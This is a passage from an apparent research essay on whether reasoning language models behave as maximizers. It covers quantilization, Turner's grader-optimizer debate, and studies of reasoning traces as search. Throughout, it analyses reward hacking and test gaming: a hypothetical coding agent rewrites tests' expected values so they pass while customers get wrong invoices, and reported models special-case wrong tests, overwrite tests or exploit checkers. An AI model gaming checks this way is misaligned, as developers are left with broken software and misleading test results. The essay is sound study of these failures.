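A simpler limit, and a more useful one for rare disasters, is that best-of-$n$ makes an output at most $n$ times as likely as it was under the proposer, because an output can be chosen only if it is among the samples. The KL-penalized optimum has no such fixed limit.

*Quantilization*, a design proposed by the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor, deliberately builds in such a ceiling. The designer picks a base distribution, for instance the repairs that ordinary programmers make, and a fraction $q$. The agent samples from the base distribution, restricted to the top-scoring fraction $q$ of what it would produce. No option becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If programmers' repairs cause some amount of damage on average, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ causes at most ten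 times as much on average. The guarantee holds even if nobody knows which repairs are harmful and the harmful ones score highest.

A quantilizer gives up some performance when the scorer is good, but does well when it isn't. In the heavy-tailed example, a random draw from the top tenth has an average true value of about 0.9, compared with 0.8 for the best of ten and 0.3 for the best of 1,000. Few plans in the top tenth are there because of an enormous scoring error, and a random draw is no more likely to pick one of those than any other plan in the top tenth.

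Turner objects by asking where the base distribution would come from, how the designer would set the cutoff, and whether any cutoff would give mostly good plans if the base were a uniform distribution over everything an agent could do. These questions can't be answered from the mathematics, which only limits how much selection amplifies a danger already present in the base distribution. Multiplying a risk by ten is tolerable if the risk is tiny, but not if it is substantial.

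### One plan in a million

Suppose that one plan in a million exploits an error in the scorer and so scores higher than every plan that doesn't. An argmax over all plans is certain to choose it. A random sample of three plans has a three in a million chance of including it, and a sample of 1,000 has a chance of about one in a thousand.

But agents rarely generate ideas at random. Suppose someone tells the proposer to find any plan that passes, and it predicts the scorer's ratings well enough to produce the deceptive plan one time in ten. Three candidates would then include that plan 27% of the time, as often as about 316,000 random candidates would. If the proposer produces it first, one candidate is enough and no comparison takes place.

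The chance that the candidates include the deceptive plan is $1-(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the chance that the proposer suggests it on one attempt and $n$ is the number of attempts. Going from three candidates to 1,000 multiplies $n$ by about 333, but a proposer that looks for weaknesses in the scorer can multiply $p$ by 100,000, so the number of candidates matters less than how the agent generates them.

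A short list can also be safe by the same arithmetic. If the proposer draws on what careful programmers do, $p$ may be far below one in a million, and even a long list will probably omit that plan. In the invoicing story $p$ is probably not tiny, since rewriting the expected values is an obvious use of the tool. Experiments are needed to measure how often real models list such an option.

### Turner's case against grader-optimizers

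In late 2022 Turner argued that an agent can plan well without resembling an argmax over all plans. He was criticizing alignment proposals that divide an agent into an actor, which proposes plans, and a grader, which evaluates them. A grader can be a calculation inside the agent, so his term also covers what this report calls the scorer.

Turner calls an agent a *grader-optimizer* if its main or only goal is a high output from the grader. Suppose the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce. A grader-optimizer wants plans with high estimates, and a plan that tricks the grader serves this aim at least as well as one that makes diamonds. It therefore searches for the grader's mistakes. Turner was about 95% confident that developers will not train a grader that can withstand an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident that even a grader reasonably smarter than the actor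 would fail.

He explained the idea with a parable about a mother whose son is in trouble at school. She can raise evaluation-child, who cares about what she would evaluate as hard work and good behaviour, or value-child, who cares about working hard and behaving well. At first the two boys act alike. But evaluation-child chooses plans by consulting a mental model of his mother, and he discovers that she has a crush on the gym teacher, so plans involving the teacher score slightly too high. He starts to work a little less and spend more time near the gym. Much later, when he is far more intelligent, he finds that writing a strange string of symbols on a blackboard and tilting his head at the right angle makes his model of her return ten million instead of the usual eight or nine.

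Value-child might also make mistakes about what counts as hard work, but he has no reason to look for the symbols. When he predicts that a plan involves no work, he drops it. Turner adds that an agent able to think about its own thinking will avoid ideas likely to fool it, because being fooled would get it less of what it wants. For example, a planner that cares about diamonds would not dwell on imagining a manipulator who persuades it to make none.

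Turner also doesn't think the values have to be exact. If one student cares slightly more about grades and another slightly more about learning, they will study somewhat differently, but both will probably do well. He argues that an evaluation has to be right everywhere if an agent tries to maximize it over every plan, whereas a value only has to influence decisions well in the situations that come up.

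Early readers thought Turner was condemning any use of evaluation, so he added a clarification in December 2022. Someone whose only goal is to carry out whichever plan he would rate as most fun is a grader-optimizer, but someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not. Turner also wrote that if he is grumpy while considering one of three research directions, he may wrongly reject it. This is a mild form of the optimizer's curse, and he doesn't expect it to be fatal.

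He expected few problems from misleading inputs when an agent chooses from a small set of simple actions. But if an action can be a three-paragraph description in English, he thought a smart agent that aims at approval would find descriptions that seriously mislead whoever approves them. Many reasoning traces are longer than three paragraphs.

### Does a short list make an agent safer?

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed that grader-optimizers have the problem Turner describes but denied that weighing two or three plans by itself protects an agent from it. Those plans are presumably not random, so any protection depends on how the agent generated them.

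Shah considered several possible answers. The agent might consider only plans similar to ones people have already tried and seen the results of. He thought this would meaningfully improve safety for a while, but expected that people would eventually want novel plans. The agent might choose from a safe subset of plans, but then somebody has to define the subset and explain why the agent stays inside it. It might select plans according to its values, but then somebody has to instil the right values. Or nothing might select the plans strongly, which Shah took to mean that the agent isn't very capable.

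Turner replied that Shah was arguing from selection in general, and asked for an account of what happens inside the agent. He thought values direct the search, so the search does not push against them as it pushes against a grader. Shah answered that wrong values are dangerous because they direct the search. If a trainer mistakes pictures of diamonds for diamonds and rewards a plan that produced the pictures, the agent may come to value pictures. It will then use its search to pursue them as hard as it would have pursued diamonds. Shah also rejected the claim that a grader must be perfect, saying it only has to be robust enough that this particular agent can't exploit its errors.

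They also disagreed about whether an agent that reflects on its own thinking would avoid fooling its scorer. Shah pointed out that an agent that wants only a high score has no reason to consider fooling the scorer a mistake. Shah added that an agent that wants diamonds still has to decide whether a cheaper process that leaves a few more impurities makes diamonds or something else. If the agent ran vast factories, even a tiny saving would be worth a lot of thought, which might lead it to a self-serving definition of a diamond. Turner responded that both agents could run into such errors, but only the grader-optimizer looks for them.

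The two sides are closer on short lists than the exchange suggests. Turner remarked elsewhere in the discussion that he rarely considers more than three plans, and that most of the choosing happens earlier, in the habits of thought that bring those plans to mind. Shah also focuses on those habits, but they disagree about how far anyone can trust them. Turner's better argument doesn't depend on the number of plans. Evaluation-child is dangerous even with a list of three, because he writes the list by asking what would impress his model of his mother. Value-child could rate 1,000 plans and suffer only the ordinary curse, which is mild or severe depending on the tails of his errors.

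One participant observed that a proposer trained on past results leans toward plans that have scored well, rather than toward any plan that would score well. The same gap between sampled and unsampled rewards protects a policy during policy-gradient training, and it protects a proposer to the extent that its new plans resemble its old ones.

A planner can also consider only a few candidates at each step but many in total. Turner sketched a planner in code that starts with a plan to do nothing, generates five modifications, accepts the first that it predicts will produce more diamonds, and repeats until it finds no improvement. After forty rounds it has generated 200 candidates, with each batch built on the last accepted plan. If its predictions contain an error that grows as the plan changes in a certain direction, a series of small predicted improvements can move the plan in that direction.

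### Would agents that forgo argmax lose?

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who often writes about AI alignment, argued that a developer whose AI doesn't approximate argmax will lose a fair contest, such as economic competition from equal starting points, to one whose AI does. A safer way of choosing would be of little use if the developers who adopted it went out of business. Another commenter made the related point that planning may be an effective ingredient of capable systems, in which case people will have to learn to use it safely.

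Turner thought Wei Dai had it backwards, because an agent that searches every plan has to spend effort defending its scorer against plans its search finds, effort that an agent that ignores large regions of useless or treacherous plans can use productively.

The calculation above suggests that either can be right. With normal errors, an agent that takes the best of 1,000 plans gets a true value of 2.3, against 0.6 for a rival that considers three, so Wei Dai's agent wins easily. With heavy-tailed errors, the wider search loses, with 0.3 against 0.5. The outcome depends on both the scorer and what the contest rewards. If customers eventually notice wrong invoices, scoring errors hurt the agent. If the contest is a leaderboard that counts passed tests, a plan that exploits flaws in the tests wins, and an agent that refuses to look for such plans is at a disadvantage.

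Wei Dai then asked whether Turner's agent isn't still running an argmax over the plans it hasn't ruled out. He pointed out that people consider few plans and have ordinary values, yet regularly reason their way into cults and destructive ideologies. He added that an AI as competent as a whole society might need to search as much as a society does, and would then come across as many dangerous ideas. Turner answered that many of those people had been deliberately persuaded by others. Wei Dai thought that many of the ideologies came from people honestly trying to answer hard questions, and Turner conceded that dangerous thoughts might be more common than he had assumed. But he kept to his main claim, that a search aimed at fooling the scorer is much worse than one that occasionally fools it by accident.

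## The argument that written reasoning restores maximization

Policy-gradient training can't reinforce a loophole that the model never tries. But a programmer who reads about a new tool can think of a use for it, judge that the idea would work, and try it the same day. If a language model can do the same by reasoning in writing, much of the protection that training gives may disappear.

### Four premises

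The argument runs as follows.

1. The context, meaning everything the model has read and written so far, can describe an option that the model never sampled in training.
2. The model can score that option against a goal that somebody has stated.
3. The model does whatever it scored highest.
4. The options that score highest on the goal as stated are often not what the person meant.

The first three premises imply that an agent can choose an option it has never been rewarded for choosing. The fourth premise makes this a problem. Without it, there is no cause for alarm, because an agent that uses an unfamiliar debugger well is doing the same thing.

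In the invoicing case, the agent gets the idea of rewriting the tests' expected values from the new tool's description. The developer asked for a passing test suite, so in its trace the agent rates this above repairing the rounding function. It then issues the command, although no training run rewarded it for using this tool. The tests pass, and the customers keep getting wrong invoices.

The agent in this story got its goal from the request. It doesn't want reward, and the developer it is working for gives it none. So the argument is compatible with everything Turner wrote in 2022 about how reward shapes habits. The agent also compares only two options, so the argument doesn't restore an argmax over all plans.

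*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) makes a stronger claim. It argues that when developers combine automatic checks with a reward model and a monitor that reads the reasoning trace, the combination is just a new, still imperfect reward, and that "the policy is maximizing reward, as we are training it to do". This fairly describes training, but not necessarily the finished policy. The essay also calls the desired behaviour "metastable", a physics term for a state that is stable against small disturbances even though a better one exists. Random sampling may never lead a policy to the better-scoring behaviour, but reading about that behaviour might. The four premises are meant to supply this step.

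### The exception for planners

Turner limited *Reward is not the optimization target* to methods without a model of the environment, and his critics have emphasized the methods this excludes. Their standard example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go, chess and shogi. AlphaZero has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from a position. Before each move, a search program uses the network to explore many continuations, averages the resulting estimates, and favours the moves whose continuations look best. AlphaZero can therefore choose a move it never played in training.

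One critic argued that such a system does maximize reward, because with enough search, more continuations reach the end of the game, where the rules give the true result, and the network's errors have little effect. The critic pointed to programs that give up territory or pieces when they are ahead, because the search counts only whether they win, not by how much. A player with only a habit of capturing pieces wouldn't do this.

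Turner disagreed. He said he would call reward a system's target if the system got most of its strength from searching directly on reward. But AlphaZero's search mostly uses a learned estimate, which reflects whatever past rewards trained the network to rate highly. The critic answered that the estimate only caches the search's results, and that further search eventually corrects it.

They are partly talking about different amounts of search. A short search maximizes the learned estimate, while an unlimited one would maximize the true result. Their disagreement hardly matters for the argument about reasoning models, because in both cases the system picks the option that its search scores highest, regardless of that option's history.

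The comparison with language models is looser than the critics suggest. DeepMind's engineers wrote AlphaZero's search and gave it the exact rules of the game. A language model has to learn to search, if it searches at all, and usually has to guess what an action would lead to. A coding agent can avoid some of this guessing by running the tests, but the results correct only its mistakes about passing them, not its mistakes about whether customers will get the right invoices. More search would then improve the agent's grasp of the stated goal much faster than its grasp of what the developer meant.

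### A script for getting paperclips

A pseudonymous writer, Veedrac, made a version of the argument in 2022 without assuming an agent or any reward training. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* is a thought experiment about a text model that only answers questions. The model has no goals and no memory between answers. Its owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it recommends two online shops. The owner asks for a better way, and the model replies with a short program that queries the model for a list of ideas, requests code from it to carry out each idea, and runs all the code.

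Nobody trained the model to write this program. Veedrac points out that training can't have penalized or rewarded a response to a question that never came up. The model only had to have learned that such programs exist, that language models can write simple code, and that trying many ideas would probably produce more paperclips. It made up a name for the file that runs the model because it didn't have the real one. When the owner forbade it to call itself, it suggested getting another model and prompting that one for the program.

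Veedrac concludes that the danger lies in being very good at general tasks, because a system with that ability can find dangerous solutions that work, and agents are just one of those solutions. A commenter objected that the essay presents an intuition as an argument, and that it makes no sense to separate agency from the power to optimize under any reasonable definition of the two.

The story is invented, so it can't show that a real model would answer this way. It makes the first two premises plausible together, because a model needs much the same knowledge to describe a new option as to judge whether it would work. The story is weakest on the third premise, because in Veedrac's telling the owner reads the program and decides not to run it, whereas a coding agent with permission to issue commands can act on its verdict without a person reviewing it first.

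### The policy as a sum over traces

A little probability shows where the reasoning enters. Let $c$ be the context, $a$ an action and $\tau$ a trace that the model might write before acting. Then

$$P(a\mid c)=\sum_{\tau} P(\tau\mid c)\,P(a\mid c,\tau).$$

The first factor is the chance that the model writes a particular trace, and the second is the chance that it takes the action after writing that trace. The model writes one trace per attempt, but its overall chance of taking the action is the sum of these products over all possible traces. An action can be very unlikely after most traces but quite likely after those that describe and recommend it.

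Training adjusts both factors. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the policy-gradient update for one attempt becomes

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,(R-b)\big[\nabla_\theta\log P(\tau\mid c)+\nabla_\theta\log P(a\mid c,\tau)\big].$$

If an attempt scores above average, the update makes its reasoning more likely in that context and its action more likely after that reasoning. The update can therefore reinforce a habit of comparing options, as well as the particular repair that the comparison led to.

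Suppose the agent compares options in 20% of its traces and passes the tests in 90% of those. In the other 80% it starts on its first idea and passes 60% of the time. It earns every pass in training honestly. At a learning rate of 1, about 33 average updates raise the share of comparing traces from 20% to 90%. The developer then adds the new tool. Suppose the agent now rewrites the tests in 30% of comparing traces and in none of the others. The chance of rewriting would have been 6% before training and is 27% after it, although the agent never tried rewriting during training and was never rewarded for it.

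The 30% is an assumption, and training on honest repairs might well reduce it, because the same updates teach the agent what to do after a comparison. But the example shows how rewarding one set of actions can raise the probability of another.

Reasoning can also help a model find a loophole during training. Suppose the model would find it once in a million attempts without reasoning, but once in a thousand with it. A run of 10,000 attempts would then include about ten uses of the loophole, and the updates could begin to reinforce it directly. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. Several OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, engaged in specification gaming after repeatedly reflecting on their attempts within a single context, without any training on tasks of that kind.

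### Honest answers that taught a model to cheat

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) changed a model's reasoning while rewarding only honest answers. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, they gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simple coding problems and their test cases. One test in each problem was wrong, so the model could pass every test only by writing a special case for the wrong one.

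They first told the model to make sure it passed the tests, even by special-casing, or it wouldn't be rewarded. Under this instruction it cheated 28% of the time. To find honest answers, they generated ten per problem, filtered out the cheats with another language model, and checked the rest by hand, which caught two or three more. This left 146 examples with honest final answers. They then removed the instruction to cheat from these examples and trained the model on them.

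On new problems of the same kind, the retrained model cheated significantly more often than it had before training. When the researchers left the instruction in the training examples, cheating fell, as one would expect from training on honest answers.

The reasoning in the training traces likely explains this. Half of the traces mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% identified a wrong test. In one example, the task was to return the smallest of three numbers, and a test incorrectly gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The trace points out the error and discusses adding a condition to get around it, then settles on implementing the correct logic first. Training on these traces with the instruction removed taught the model to reason this way unprompted.

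The sum over traces helps explain the result. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that training raises the share of traces that focus on passing the tests from 10% to 50%, and lowers the chance that such a trace ends in a cheat from 60% to 30%. Cheating then rises from 6% to 15%. If a model writes such traces 90% of the time both before and after training, the same drop from 60% to 30% lowers its cheating from 54% to 27%. This pattern matches what Azarbal and colleagues saw when they trained other models on the same data. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with. All of them cheated more than they did after training with the instruction left in.

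The transfer between models is also evidence against a rival explanation, that models pick up traits from text that doesn't visibly express them. This effect occurs mainly when the same base model wrote the text. It may still account for some of the rise in GPT-4o-mini, where the increase was largest. Training on the answers with the reasoning deleted would be a further check, which Azarbal agreed would be valuable.

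Turner counts the result as a success for his view that reward reinforces the computations behind an action. The result fits that view, but the researchers copied text into the training set, so they tested whether the words in a trace affect later behaviour, not whether the hidden computation that produced those words does. They also trained the model to imitate selected examples instead of using policy gradient, although each example pushes on the two factors in the same way as a rewarded attempt. The researchers say the procedure is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat.

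The experiment gives the four premises limited support. It is evidence that training can make a model more likely to consider a loophole even when the training never rewards taking one. It doesn't show that the model compares options and takes the best, because a model that has just written about a wrong test might special-case the test simply by association.

### Reasoning that no longer does anything

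Training can also preserve written reasoning that has no effect on the action, because reward strengthens even remarks that merely happened to accompany success. Researchers call this *vestigial reasoning*, after organs that evolution never removed.

For example, researchers in a loan-approval experiment rewarded a model for following a secret rule, such as approving applicants who mentioned being Canadian. The model learned the rule and kept writing explanations of its decisions. When the researchers made it answer immediately, without writing a trace, its decisions were mostly the same. In the sum, $P(a\mid c,\tau)$ had become nearly the same for every $\tau$.

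This is a problem for anyone who reads a comparison in a trace and infers that the model chose by comparing. It is less of a problem for the invoicing case, because the loan model had many rewarded attempts to learn a shortcut from the application to the decision, whereas the coding agent has had none with the new tool. If the agent uses the tool cleverly the first time, it must have worked out what the tool is good for, either in the trace or inside the network.

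### How the premises might fail

When an agent reaches a loophole by comparing options, the probability that it exploits the loophole is the product of three probabilities, one for each of the first three premises. Suppose the agent describes rewriting the tests in 80% of its traces, rates that option highest in 30% of those, and goes on to issue the command in half of the traces where it rates it highest. It then rewrites the tests 12% of the time. If any one of the three probabilities is close to zero, the product is too, so a critic only has to show that one of them is.

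The critic can first reply that training shapes which options the model thinks of. Even when the context describes a tool, the model still has to think of misusing it. An agent whose training rewarded thousands of careful repairs may list three ways to fix the rounding and never mention the expected values. This reply is good when the model has to work out the loophole for itself, but much weaker when the context practically names it, as a description of a tool for overwriting test files does. Training also doesn't necessarily make the list of options safer, since the perfect-labels experiment showed that it can make a model consider cheating more often.

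The scoring is also open to doubt. AlphaZero's rules fix what counts as a win, but a language model writes new ratings each time. It may call the rewriting efficient in one trace and dishonest in the next. If no single scoring rule produces the ratings, the model has nothing definite to maximize, and it is more accurate to say it has habits of judgement. Many of these habits come from human text, in which programmers rarely approve of silencing a failing test.

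This seems right as a description, and it makes the idealized maximizer a poor model of what happens. But it is less reassuring in practice, because an agent that rates the rewriting highest in three traces out of ten will still damage many projects. Inconsistent judgement also matters less when the agent can run the test suite, which returns the same result every time.

A model can reach a clear verdict in its reasoning and still not act on it. Acting on a verdict is itself a trained disposition, and companies train their models to refuse certain requests. In some of the perfect-labels traces, the model's action doesn't match its verdict. In one, the model writes that the function must handle special cases to pass the tests and that it will implement the function that way, but it then writes a correct solution with no special cases.

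Ordinary training, however, rewards reasoning about a hard problem only if the model then acts on its conclusions, so every task where reasoning helps should strengthen the habit of acting on them. To refuse, the model has to recognize when to make an exception to this habit. It probably recognizes a blatant cheat, but it may not recognize one that it has just described in its reasoning as "aligning the expected values with current behaviour".

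The critics' best case is against the last premise, which assumes that the model takes the stated goal literally. The sorcerer's broom floods the workshop because it has no understanding of what people want from a full cauldron. A language model has that understanding, so when asked to make the test suite pass, it will normally recognize that the developer wants working software. If it scores its options accordingly, repairing the code scores far higher than rewriting the tests, and the argmax is what the developer wanted. Much of the early writing about maximizers assumed that a designer has to write the goal out in full. A request to a language model leaves most of the goal unstated, and the model usually fills in the rest correctly.

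But an agent can understand what the developer wants without scoring options by it, just as a student can game an exam while knowing what the exam is for. Training also tends to use goals that a program can check, so it may teach the model to take "make the tests pass" more literally than a colleague would. Scoring options by common sense is also fallible, and most reliable when the options are familiar. For example, 4,000 buckets is clearly too many, but programmers argue about when it is acceptable to change a test.

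The first three replies show that training shapes what the model lists, how it rates the list and whether it acts on the rating. This refutes the claim that reasoning automatically turns a model into a maximizer, but it doesn't show that any of the three probabilities is small. A learned tendency can be strong, and two of the three probably grow as training makes reasoning more useful. The reply about common sense goes further, because it gives a reason to expect good choices even from a model that lists many options and always takes the best one.

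### A habit of looking for whatever passes

An agent could also use the new tool to cheat without comparing options. Suppose its training tasks had various flaws. In one, a file contained the answers; in another, the test script accepted any output of the right length. No single trick worked in every task, but looking for what the checker tests and satisfying it in the easiest way often worked. The updates would strengthen this general habit through parameters that the tricks share. When the agent later reads about a tool that can overwrite the tests, it would recognize the tool as a way to pass and use it out of habit, without comparing that with a repair.

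On this account, reward strengthens what has already succeeded, as critics of the older picture say. But the model can still find a loophole it has never tried, contrary to what those critics conclude, because what succeeded was a way of looking for loopholes. The account also predicts an agent less extreme than a maximizer, one that stops once the tests pass and has no reason to take extreme steps to make passing more certain.

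*Investigating reward hacking*, by the research non-profit EleutherAI, provides some direct evidence for such a habit. EleutherAI built a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, then fine-tuned models on some of the exploits and tested them on others. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models became significantly more likely to use exploits they hadn't been trained on. Alibaba's Qwen models improved on the unfamiliar exploits only when the prompt explicitly asked them to cheat. So training on a few exploits can produce a general habit, but it doesn't always.

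A habit can also be much narrower. In *Steering RL Training*, a small Qwen model with its written reasoning switched off learned within 80 to 100 training steps to overwrite the tests. It tried to do so even when its answer was correct. This looks like a reflex, since a correct answer passes anyway, but a maximizer unsure of its answer would also overwrite the tests to be safe.

### Telling the accounts apart

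Any of these agents might rewrite the expected values, so a single case of cheating is little help in deciding which account is true. Researchers would have to change the situation and see whether the agent's choice changes. The table lists what each account predicts for an agent that could use the new tool to fake a pass.

| Change to the invoicing case | Habit tied to specific actions | Comparison in the trace | General habit of seeking a pass |
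|---|---|---|---|
| None; the tool is new | Ignores the tool, except by chance | Uses the tool if the trace rates rewriting highest | Uses the tool |
| The developer says that only correct invoices matter, whatever the tests show | No change | Switches to the repair | Still makes the tests pass |
| A third option appears that is even more certain to pass | No change | Switches to the third option | Takes whichever option it notices first |
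| Researchers replace the trace's verdict with the opposite one | Little change | Follows the new verdict | Little change |

Changing the goal is probably the most informative of these. If the tool and the tests stay the same, an agent that compares options against whatever goal it has been given should still choose differently when the goal changes, while an agent with a general habit of trying to pass tests should be slow to change its choices.

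*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) gives a working example of this kind of test. The researchers trained language models on maths problems whose prompts contained a hint giving away the answer. They then removed the hint or replaced it with a wrong one. A three-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to copy the hint failed in both cases. If it had checked the hint against the problem, it should have rejected at least some of the wrong hints. Copying them suggests a shortcut, though a model too weak to check the answer might also have relied on the hint after considering it.

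The accounts can also be true together. A general habit of seeking a pass might determine which options an agent writes down, and the agent might then choose among them by actually comparing them. That agent would switch to a third option that was more certain to pass, but would pay little attention to a developer who said that only the invoices mattered.

Replacing the verdict is the hardest of these tests to interpret. If the agent follows the new verdict, the written text evidently affects its choice. But if the agent ignores it, the agent may be acting from habit or may have compared the options inside the network before writing anything.

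## Whether reasoning traces work as a search

A language model's reasoning works as a search only if the options it writes down and the ratings it gives them determine what it does. To check this, researchers need a task where they can identify every option in a trace and work out which one a real search would choose. This is hard in a software project but much easier in board games and logic puzzles, which provide most of the direct evidence.

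### Search trees from a board game

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 language models play each other at four-in-a-row. Players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game is probably rarer online than chess, so a model is less likely to play it from memory. Each pair of models played four games, 1,404 in total.

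Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic release only summaries of their leading models' traces, which leave out intermediate steps. The researchers could read full traces from 14 of the models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, and collected 9,696 of them. GPT-5 then converted each trace into a *search tree*. The first level of the tree holds the moves the model considered making, the second holds the opponent's replies to each of them, and so on. A person also converted 140 traces by hand. GPT-5's tree was identical to the person's in 75% of cases, and the rest typically differed by a single move. The main finding concerns deep moves, and GPT-5 found about as many of those as the person did.

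Models that wrote larger trees won more often. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote larger trees and won more games at the higher of two effort settings, so writing more seems to help even when the network is the same. But the trees were shallow, with an average maximum depth across models of 1.78 plies (a *ply* is one move by one player) and a range of 1.00 to 3.48. The typical model considered its own move and often, but not always, a reply. Earlier research put human players of this game at four to six plies, but it inferred depth from people's moves instead of reading it from a written record, so the comparison is rough.

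Breadth, the number of first moves a model considered, predicted how often it won ($p = 0.0025$). Depth, how far ahead it looked, did not detectably improve the prediction once the researchers accounted for breadth ($p = 0.82$). This is only weak evidence that looking further ahead is useless, because there were so few models and breadth and depth tended to rise together.

### Four accounts of how a model picks its move

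To find out how the tree affects the move, Chen and colleagues fitted four rules to the choices of 13 models, leaving out a fourteenth that had produced too few usable trees. Every rule rates a position with the same kind of scorer, $h$, which counts each side's pieces near the centre and its unblocked lines of two, three and four. They fitted the weights in $h$ to each model's moves, so $h$ represents what that model seems to prefer, whether or not it is good play.

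The *full-tree* rule rates the positions at the ends of the branches and carries the ratings back up, assuming that the model will choose the highest-rated continuation and its opponent the lowest. The *myopic* rule rates only the position immediately after each first move and ignores the rest of the tree. The *discounted* rule mixes the two. When it is the opponent's turn in position $s$, it gives that position the value

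$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \min_{s'} V(s'),$$

where $s'$ ranges over the positions after each reply in the tree. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the deeper moves count. With $\gamma = 0$ this is the myopic rule, and with $\gamma = 1$ it is the full-tree rule. The *no-tree* rule ignores the trace and applies $h$ to every legal move.

Each rule then turns its ratings into probabilities with the softmax function. Suppose a trace contains moves A and B. The position after A is rated 5, but the opponent has a reply that lowers the rating to 1. The position after B is rated 3, and the opponent's best reply lowers the rating to 2. A third legal move, C, would be rated 6, but it isn't in the trace.

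| Rule | Rating of A | Rating of B | Most likely move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-tree | 1 | 2 | B (73%) |
| Discounted, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 3 | 2.5 | A (62%) |
| Myopic | 5 | 3 | A (88%) |
| No-tree | 5 | 3 | C (71%) |

The models wrote down replies and counter-replies, but the myopic rule, which ignores them, predicted moves better than the full-tree and no-tree rules for all 13 models. On turns where the myopic and full-tree rules disagreed, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The best-fitting $\gamma$ was close to zero for every model.

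The result may have arisen because the scorer was bad at rating deep positions, so the researchers repeated the analysis with a more general scorer that counts each side's pieces in every possible line of four. The myopic rule still predicted better than the full-tree rule for every model. But $\gamma$ was zero in only ten of the 13 models. It was between 0.21 and 0.44 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and both settings of GPT-OSS-120B, so the deeper moves may have had a modest influence in those models.

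The "myopic" models still took their opponents into account. An opponent's threats are already visible in the position after a move, and models that gave those threats more weight won more games.

### Deleting part of the trace

A model could choose its move first and write the analysis afterwards, so a good fit doesn't prove that the analysis influenced the move. To test for that influence, Chen and colleagues deleted parts of three models' traces and had each model answer again from what was left, with almost no room for new reasoning.

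| What the researchers deleted | Moves that changed |
|---|---|
| The final announcement of the move | 0–2.1% |
| The announcement and all analysis of the chosen move | 32–60% |
| The announcement and the longest analysis of another move | 0–1.2% |
| As in the second row, but keeping the first-step analysis | 2.5–4.5% |
| As in the second row, but keeping the first-step and deeper analysis | 2.1–3.7% |

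The written analysis evidently affects the model's moves, unlike the explanations in the loan-approval experiment, which the model could leave out with little effect on its decisions. The third row rules out the possibility that any large deletion disturbs the model. Putting back the first-step analysis restored nearly all the original moves, and putting back the rest made little further difference.

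The models still chose the same move in 40–68% of cases after all their analysis of it was removed. They could often reach that move from the board and the remaining paragraphs, or from a preference they already had.

The deletion test is also weaker evidence about deep analysis than it seems. The researchers sorted paragraphs by the moves they mention, so a sentence such as "this move looks strong" counts as first-step analysis. The model may have written that verdict after looking several plies ahead, in which case restoring the verdict would also restore the effect of the deeper analysis. The test therefore shows only that the model doesn't need to reread its deep analysis. The fitted rules provide some evidence that deep analysis didn't shape the verdicts, because otherwise the full-tree rule should have predicted the moves better than it did.

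### What a shallow search means for the maximizer

The myopic rule is a soft version of argmax over the moves the model named. The study is therefore evidence against deep search, but not against the idea that a model picks the best of the options it has described. It even supports this idea a little, since one scoring rule per model predicted moves better than the alternatives. But the researchers fitted the weights to each model's moves and excluded turns where the chosen move wasn't in the tree. A model with several separate habits could look much the same.

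Some models did most of their choosing before they rated any moves. Chen and colleagues measured how much better they could predict a model's move once they knew which moves its trace named. This helped a lot for models that named only a few moves, because a model that names two moves out of thirty has already rejected the other 28 without writing about them. It added little to the scorer's predictions for models that named many.

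A shallow search makes some of the extreme plans in the older literature less likely, but it can still be unsafe. The agent that copies itself to keep a cauldron full does so for a benefit many steps away, so an agent that ignores distant steps would have no reason to copy itself. In the invoicing case, however, the benefit of rewriting the tests arrives after one command, while the harm comes later, when a customer receives a wrong bill. An agent that rates each option by its immediate result could rewrite the tests even if it cares about the invoices.

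Search depth also matters less in language than in a board game. Four-in-a-row requires a player to think through a plan one move at a time, whereas a coding agent can write "add a script that repairs the tests whenever they fail" and rate the whole plan as a single option. A model could therefore choose a long plan without a deep search if a short description makes the plan sound good.

### Stopping at the first solution

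A model that compares options also has to decide when to stop looking for more. Hou and Tang studied this in *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026), using puzzles that have several correct answers. In the simpler kind of puzzle, the model assigns five items to five places, given facts such as "item 1 is not in place 2". The researchers knew every valid answer in advance and told the models that any of them would do.

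Four open-weight models each answered the same question 32 times. On puzzles with six solutions, a model's most common solution made up 58–72% of its valid answers. If the model had chosen among the solutions at random with equal probability, the most common one would have made up about 26%. The most common solution was also often the same across models.

A simple search procedure predicts many of these favourites. It starts with the item that the facts allow in the fewest places, tries those places in the order in which the puzzle lists them, backs up when it gets stuck, and stops at the first complete solution. Hou and Tang wrote down the procedure's predictions for new puzzles before collecting any answers. They compared it with a procedure that takes the items in name order, using versions of the puzzles where the two predict different solutions. In the three main models, 42–48% of answers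 matched the first procedure, 11–16% matched the second, and roughly 40% matched neither.

Changing the order of the puzzle's place declarations and facts gives stronger evidence. Reversing both orders moved the answers by 42–49 percentage points toward the solution that the search would then reach first. Shuffling the orders at random made the answers much more varied, but asking the model to choose a solution at random had almost no effect. A model that takes the first solution it finds would behave this way, because an instruction to be random doesn't change which solution comes first. Hou and Tang describe their procedure as a predictor of the answers, not as the computation inside the network.

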